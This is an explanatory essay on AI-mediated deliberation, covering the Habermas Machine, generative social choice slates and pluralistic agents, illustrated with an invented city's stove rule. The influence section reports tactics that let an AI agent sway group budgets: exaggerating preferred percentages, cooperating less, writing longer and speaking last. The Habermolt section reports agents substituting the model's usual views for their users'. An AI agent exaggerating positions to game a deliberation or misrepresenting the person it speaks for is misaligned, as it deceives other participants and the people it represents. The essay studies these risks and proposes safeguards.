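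Some tasks need a single verdict. The council has to pass one stove rule or keep the existing one. An AI agent that handles heater grant applications must approve or refuse each one, and a moderation tool must leave a post up or take it down. A company that releases one chatbot to everybody has to choose how it behaves when users give no instructions. Equal approval from opposing sides can help choose the wording of an answer about stoves, but people who agree that the answer describes the options fairly may still disagree about which to adopt. A group can sometimes draft a new proposal that more of its members accept, but if it can't, someone has to decide which option to adopt.

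For the stove rule, the council should decide how to combine the rankings, using its usual voting procedure. An AI system can apply that procedure, say that it has done so, and report whether the winner would change under another common rule, with different weights, or with one option removed. It shouldn't choose the procedure. If the council has no procedure for three options, it should adopt one before anyone collects the rankings, because afterwards each group can work out which rule lets it win.

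## Drafting a shared position through deliberation

A voting rule takes the options and people's rankings as they are, but discussion can change both. In the invented city, the wood-heating households ranked the phase-out last because, unlike the ban, it offered them no compensation on a fixed date. Suppose somebody asks them for their reason, and the council then drafts a phase-out with compensation on a fixed date. If the households now rank it second, behind no change, it beats both the ban and no change, and the cycle disappears.

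Citizens' assemblies already draft shared recommendations by having randomly selected residents discuss a question at length. But assemblies are slow and expensive, and few people can take part. Researchers are testing whether AI systems can help by mediating between people or by deliberating on their behalf.

### How the Habermas Machine works

The Habermas Machine, built at Google DeepMind, mediates between participants who communicate privately with it and never address one another. It is named after the theorist Jürgen Habermas, who proposed that rational people deliberating under ideal conditions would reach agreement. *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler, Bakker and colleagues, 2024) describes the procedure, which takes about 15 minutes per question.

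1. Around five participants each spend five minutes writing down their opinion, usually with reasons.
2. A language model reads the opinions and writes 16 candidate statements of the group's position.
3. A smaller model predicts how each participant would rank the candidates, judging by what that person wrote.
4. The system combines the predicted rankings by the Schulze method, a voting rule under which near-copies of a statement don't split the vote, and keeps the winner. It repeats steps 2 to 4 to give participants several winners to compare.
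5. The participants rank these statements themselves and write critiques of the one that comes top.
6. The system uses the critiques to write and select revised statements. The participants rank those too, then choose between the best original statement and the best revised one.

Step 3, the simulated election, relies on simulated judgements, but real people rank the results. A later paper, *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (Tessler, Evans and colleagues, 2026), reports that this election, rather than the drafting, did most to produce statements that groups endorsed. The small model trained on participants' rankings also predicted them better than a much larger general-purpose model did, so a city that just asked a chatbot for a compromise might get a worse one.

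### What the experiments found

The experiments involved 5,734 people in the United Kingdom. In one, a member of each of 75 groups acted as mediator and could earn a bonus for writing statements the group preferred. Participants chose the machine's statement over the human mediator's 56 per cent of the time. The human mediators had some training but weren't professionals, and this experiment left out the critiques.

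The critiques helped, as participants in three other samples preferred the revised statement to the original between 64 and 68 per cent of the time. They might have favoured a text because they had worked on it, so Tessler and colleagues also compared revised statements with ones the machine had written without seeing the critiques. Participants still ranked the revised statements higher.

Deliberation also left groups less divided. The researchers measured agreement as the gap between the shares of a group on each side of a question, which is 60 points when a group splits four to one. The gap grew by about eight points on average, but didn't change in groups whose members only read and rated one another's opinions. This effect may come more from mediation than from AI, since opinions converged in a similar way when a human mediator's statement won.

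The team then repeated the procedure with a representative sample of 200 people in an online citizens' assembly. Agreement that the country should try to reduce its prison population rose from 60 to 75 per cent, and support for easier asylum rules rose from 39 to 51 per cent. Views on Brexit didn't change. Unlike in most assemblies, participants heard from no experts, and the machine doesn't check facts. If three of the 25 invented residents who think wood smoke is harmless were in the same group of five, the group's statement could repeat their mistake.

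### A slate of statements instead of one text

A successful compromise can make a divided city look united. *Generative Social Choice* (Fish, Gölz and colleagues, 2023) describes a method that avoids this by producing a slate, a short list of statements that may contradict one another. For n people and k statements, the method looks for a statement that some group of n/k people would all rate as highly as possible. It adds that statement to the slate, sets those people aside, and repeats this with the rest. A language model writes the statements and predicts how each person would rate them.

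The method aims to choose a slate of k statements that gives n people balanced justified representation. It assigns each person to one statement, with about n/k people per statement. The slate fails if at least n/k people would all rate some other statement at or above a certain level, while each of them rates their assigned statement below it. Fish and colleagues proved that the method always passes, even when the alternatives include every statement anyone could write, assuming the model writes statements and predicts ratings perfectly.

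For the invented city, each statement in a slate of four represents 25 residents. The ban, the phase-out and no change can be three of the statements. The remaining 25 residents are 11 members of the clean-air group, eight installers and owners, and six people from wood-heating households. The fourth statement should be whatever they can best agree on, perhaps that the city should pay for replacement heaters.

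A single compromise text might read, "We want cleaner winter air, and nobody should lose their only source of heat." All three groups could sign that, but a councillor who read nothing else wouldn't know that more than a third of the city wants a ban. The slate is the better summary, but it doesn't give the council anything to adopt. A compromise text might, once somebody adds the details.

Fish and colleagues tried the method on abortion. They collected the views of 100 Americans, produced five statements, and asked a fresh sample of 100 to rate them. The researchers then matched 20 people to each statement, and 84 of the 100 said that theirs captured their view "excellently" or "exceptionally". Only one person felt less than "well" represented. The matching maximised the average rating, which would make any set of statements look better. When GPT-4o wrote five statements directly from the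 same responses, 78 people gave one of the top two ratings. The full method therefore improved the result only a little, and its main advantage is that people can check the statements against a stated standard.

Boehmer, Fish and Procaccia (2025), in a sequel also called *Generative Social Choice*, proved a weaker guarantee that holds when the model makes errors. They also gave the slate a word limit and allotted words in proportion to group size, so if nine people hold a view and one holds the opposite, the nine get nine-tenths of the space. In a 100-word summary of the stove dispute, the four residents who want the city to buy heaters before any ban would be entitled to four words. That fairly represents their share of opinion, but it is much too little if length should also reflect what people have at stake.

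### Agents that deliberate for people

Mediation still requires people to write, rank and criticise. In *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents*, Anthis, Burke and colleagues (2026) tested systems that need less of people's time. A pluralistic agent is an AI agent that interviews a person about a question and then represents that person in a discussion with other agents. Each agent sends one message per round under an alias, and a separate Policy Writer agent drafts the policy and revises it during the discussion. The researchers, from the University of Chicago and Google DeepMind, see this as a way to involve people in far more discussions than they could attend, including technical ones.

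The first experiment consisted of 1,000 deliberations among simulated people in groups of five. Each group wrote three to ten rules for AI swarms, which are large teams of AI agents working together. Every deliberation ended at the earliest round the system allowed because the simulated participants already agreed.

The simulated people rated policies generously. They gave their own group's policy 4.65 out of 5 for representing their perspective, but they also gave 3.97 to the policy of a group they had no part in. In 69 per cent of cases, they found the rule they most wanted in that other group's policy. The policies had a lot in common. For example, 916 of the 1,000 required human approval for some kinds of action.

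A likely reason is that the writer can add one rule to a list without removing another. If one agent wants human approval and another wants penalties for sabotage, the writer can include both. Agents for the three stove groups could likewise agree on clean air, affordable heat and a reasonable timetable without deciding who gives up what.

Anthis and colleagues therefore switched to a budget task, in which agents had to split 100 per cent between four priorities, so more for one meant less for the others. On privacy, for example, the priorities were consent for the use of personal data, limits on government surveillance, collecting less data, and letting people own their data and be paid for its use. The outcomes varied more and were more likely to leave somebody dissatisfied. The researchers could also measure a person's influence simply, as 100 minus the total variation distance between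 that person's preferred budget and the group's.

### Which agents had more influence

The budget experiment covered 5,947 simulated deliberations. Agents had more influence when they were instructed to write longer messages, cooperate less or ask for specific percentages, and when they spoke later. Relying on logic or on personal stories made no significant difference. Influence also differed significantly between underlying models. Claude Opus 5 had the most and Mistral Large the least, with GPT-5.6 Sol, GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 about equal in between.

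In a second run of 6,000 deliberations, every agent used a Gemini model. The same instructions mattered again, as did speaking order, and the table shows by how much.

| Change to one agent | Gain in influence, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Ten more words per message | 0.36 |
| One step less cooperative on a ten-step scale | 0.34 |
| Stating the preferred percentages | 2.45 |
| Exaggerating the preferred percentages | 2.12 |
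| Speaking one place later in the round | 0.44 |

Each effect is small, but one agent can benefit from several. If the effects add up, an agent that writes 100 words instead of five, cooperates as little as possible, states percentages and speaks last brings the budget nearly 11 points closer to its person's wishes than an agent that does the opposite. By comparison, a group's budget was only about six points closer to its own members' wishes than to those of simulated people outside the group. How well an agent is instructed could therefore matter more than whether a person has one.

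### What real participants preferred

In a preregistered study, 746 Americans tried three ways of dividing such budgets, in random order. In direct discussion, the participant debated with four AI agents playing other people. In the pluralistic agents process, an AI agent interviewed the participant and then debated in their place. In the baseline process, a single AI interviewed the participant, read four simulated interviews and wrote the policy alone.

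When participants compared the three, they gave direct discussion an average satisfaction score of 7.6 out of 10, pluralistic agents 6.9 and the single AI 6.1. Anthis and colleagues report that the agents closed 68 per cent of the satisfaction gap between the single AI and direct discussion, and 82 per cent of the fairness gap. The agents and direct discussion didn't differ significantly on fairness.

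The 68 per cent figure matches the results of a questionnaire that participants filled in after each process. Based on the researchers' effect sizes, agents recovered about 58 per cent of the gap when participants compared the processes directly, and about 40 per cent in ratings given during the discussions. Agents beat the single AI on all these measures, but how far they can replace participation depends on which measure a reader trusts.

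Participants generally thought their agents represented them accurately. Some still felt they had no agency after such a short interview, and one said their agent had been "steamrolled". Others found it hard to keep up with the bots when speaking for themselves. Direct discussion changed people's budgets slightly more than watching an agent did (15.4 points versus 13.9), so someone who sends an agent may have less chance to reconsider.

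Nobody in the study deliberated with other people. When participants were asked to imagine doing so, they split evenly between preferring deliberation and preferring agents. The results therefore show that people prefer having an agent to having one AI decide, but not that opponents would accept an agreement their agents had reached. The budgets also had no real consequences.

### Pressure on minorities

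A council might give a jointly drafted text special weight because residents helped write it and accepted it. That is a good reason only if they accepted it freely and on roughly equal terms, which is hardest to ensure for a minority.

The Habermas Machine's statements moved towards the minority's opinions after participants critiqued them, but participants themselves more often moved towards the majority. Tessler and colleagues estimated how much weight each statement gave to the minority's opinions. Minorities averaged 29 per cent of a group, and their opinions had a weight of 0.29 in the original statements and 0.36 after the critiques. Among rounds that began with disagreement, the majority grew in 29 to 32 per cent and the minority in 20 to 26 per cent.

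People may have heard better arguments from the majority, or they may have given in to pressure. In surveys, participants almost never reported unwanted pressure to adopt a view, and writing in private protects them from disapproving looks. This is good evidence against social pressure, but the participants had little at stake. A family that heats with wood might feel more pressure if its compensation depended on the group reaching agreement.

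Critics also object to making consensus the goal. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) summarises Volpe's argument that optimising for consensus may conflict with people's autonomy in discussion, and that Habermas himself didn't want deliberation organised around reaching it. Tessler and colleagues (2026) reply that common ground can include a statement of what a group still disagrees about, or acceptance of an outcome because the process was fair.

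The reply works if a system is allowed to return "we agree on compensation but not on a ban" as a successful result. A system trained to maximise endorsement will return such statements only when participants happen to like them. The hypothetical council could protect dissent more directly by letting any group attach an objection in its own words.

### Unequal skill

People who write clearly have an advantage with the Habermas Machine, because its predictions depend on what they wrote. Tessler and colleagues warn that a model's predictions may be wrong for people who struggle to express their views or who write in non-standard English. They suggest asking such people clarifying questions and letting participants see and correct the machine's predictions about them.

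With agents, people who know what instructions to give have the advantage. In Anthis and colleagues' study, 80 per cent of participants were moderately or extremely worried about this kind of manipulation. The installers' association could pay somebody to test hundreds of instructions before a stove deliberation, while a household would probably use the default instructions.

Defenders can point out that ordinary meetings are unequal too. Status and gender affect who speaks and for how long, and having agents write under aliases, with one message per round, removes some of that inequality. The researchers add that people with more detailed and assertive views may reasonably want a more forceful agent. That doesn't justify extra influence for speaking last or paying for a stronger model. Designers could remove those advantages by giving every agent the same model and word limit, rotating the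 speaking order, and stating everyone's preferred percentages at the start. Uncooperative agents are harder to deal with, because a rule against stubbornness would also weaken people who have good reason to refuse a compromise.

The Habermas Machine also depends on participants being sincere, and Tessler and colleagues accept that some may learn to manipulate it with repeated use. They recommend testing for this before anyone relies on it for real decisions.

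### The mediator's own leanings

Tessler and colleagues tested whether groups in the citizens' assembly shifted their views in the direction the machine's statements favored. They found no significant link, although the estimate was too imprecise to rule out a modest one. Outside judges also thought the machine's statements were less likely than the human mediators' to reflect the writer's own opinion.

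Agents that speak for absent people may be a bigger risk. In *Habermolt*, Low, Duys and colleagues (2026) studied a public website where agents deliberate for their users. Some agents wrote opinions from stored notes about the user, while others first interviewed the user on the topic. Opinions written without a new interview were more alike, with an average similarity of 0.745, compared with 0.649 for those written after one, on a scale where 1 means the same meaning. In one deliberation, 36 of 54 opinions written without an interview began with the same phrase.

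Only 33 opinions came from interviews on the topic, and the users who gave them may have been unusual. Still, the pattern suggests that a model fills gaps in its knowledge of a person with its own usual answer. An agent that knows a resident's job and hobbies but has never asked about her stove could report the model's usual answer about stoves as her view. Longer notes didn't make opinions more distinctive, so it is safer to interview her on the topic and let her correct the result. Habermolt lets users edit anything their agent has written and emails them weekly about an action that may have misrepresented them.

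Even a mediator with no opinion about stoves reflects choices about how to deliberate. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* reports Palomo Hernández's argument that a system's goal, training data and way of combining views all reflect assumptions about what deliberation is for. Tessler and colleagues partly agree, but see an advantage in an explicit voting rule that designers can inspect and change, for example to give minorities more weight. As with any other vote on stoves, the invented council should settle that rule before the residents start writing.

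### Agreeing on words but not on action

The quick agreement over AI swarms shows that a shared text may settle little. Dong and colleagues analysed the Habermas Machine's statements and found that vague wording doesn't even reliably win opponents over. Low and colleagues compared ten ways of producing a group statement and found that none was best at both representing the participants and giving policymakers something to act on. AI models judged the statements, and the comparison covered only ten deliberations.

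Large groups make the problem worse. Tessler and colleagues expect that statements written to win the approval of thousands of people might be short and bland. They suggest dividing 1,000 residents into 100 tables of ten, finding common ground at each table, and then repeating the process with clusters of ten tables. Residents could check the text at every stage. But if 31 per cent of these residents heated with wood, a typical table would have about three of them. Wood users could be the minority at nearly every table, and their wish for no change could be dropped from the text before the second stage.

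Dividing a budget exposes disagreements that a list of principles hides. The stove groups could be required to split a fixed sum between replacement heaters, free chimney sweeping and inspections, and to agree on a start date for the rule. A text they still accept after making these decisions is much stronger evidence of agreement than a list of principles. Splitting a budget can't settle some disputes, such as whether a ban is an unacceptable intrusion into people's homes. For those, the participants could apply the text to specific cases before they sign it.

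### People outside the discussion

Agreement among participants doesn't bind everyone else. Most of the people a policy affects won't have joined the discussion, and some won't trust its result. *The Almost Intelligent Revolution* (2026) describes an experiment in which people were less willing to join a deliberation if AI would facilitate it, especially if they were already sceptical of AI. The experiment didn't show them what the AI could produce, so seeing good results might change some minds. But if sceptics stay away, even a fair procedure will produce an unrepresentative text.

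Deliberation can also build trust between people, which private exchanges with a machine may not. Communications of the ACM's *Computation and Deliberation* accepts the statistical results for the Habermas Machine but argues that AI should support the human relationships in democratic participation. Tessler and colleagues acknowledge that a policy people support in principle may fail in practice if they don't trust one another. They respond that people left out of small meetings have needs that also matter, and that digital systems can include many more of them.

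Their best reply to worries about legitimacy is that the machine's texts are only proposals, which people can criticise, change or reject. Fish and colleagues similarly suggest that participants vote on one another's statements as well as the machine's, and reject the machine's slate if a large enough group prefers a statement it left out.

The invented council could likewise send its redrafted phase-out, with any objections attached, to every resident, including those who took no part in the deliberation. It could then hold a vote between the redraft, the ban, the original phase-out and no change. The wood-heating households could still reject the redraft, even if their agents had accepted it.
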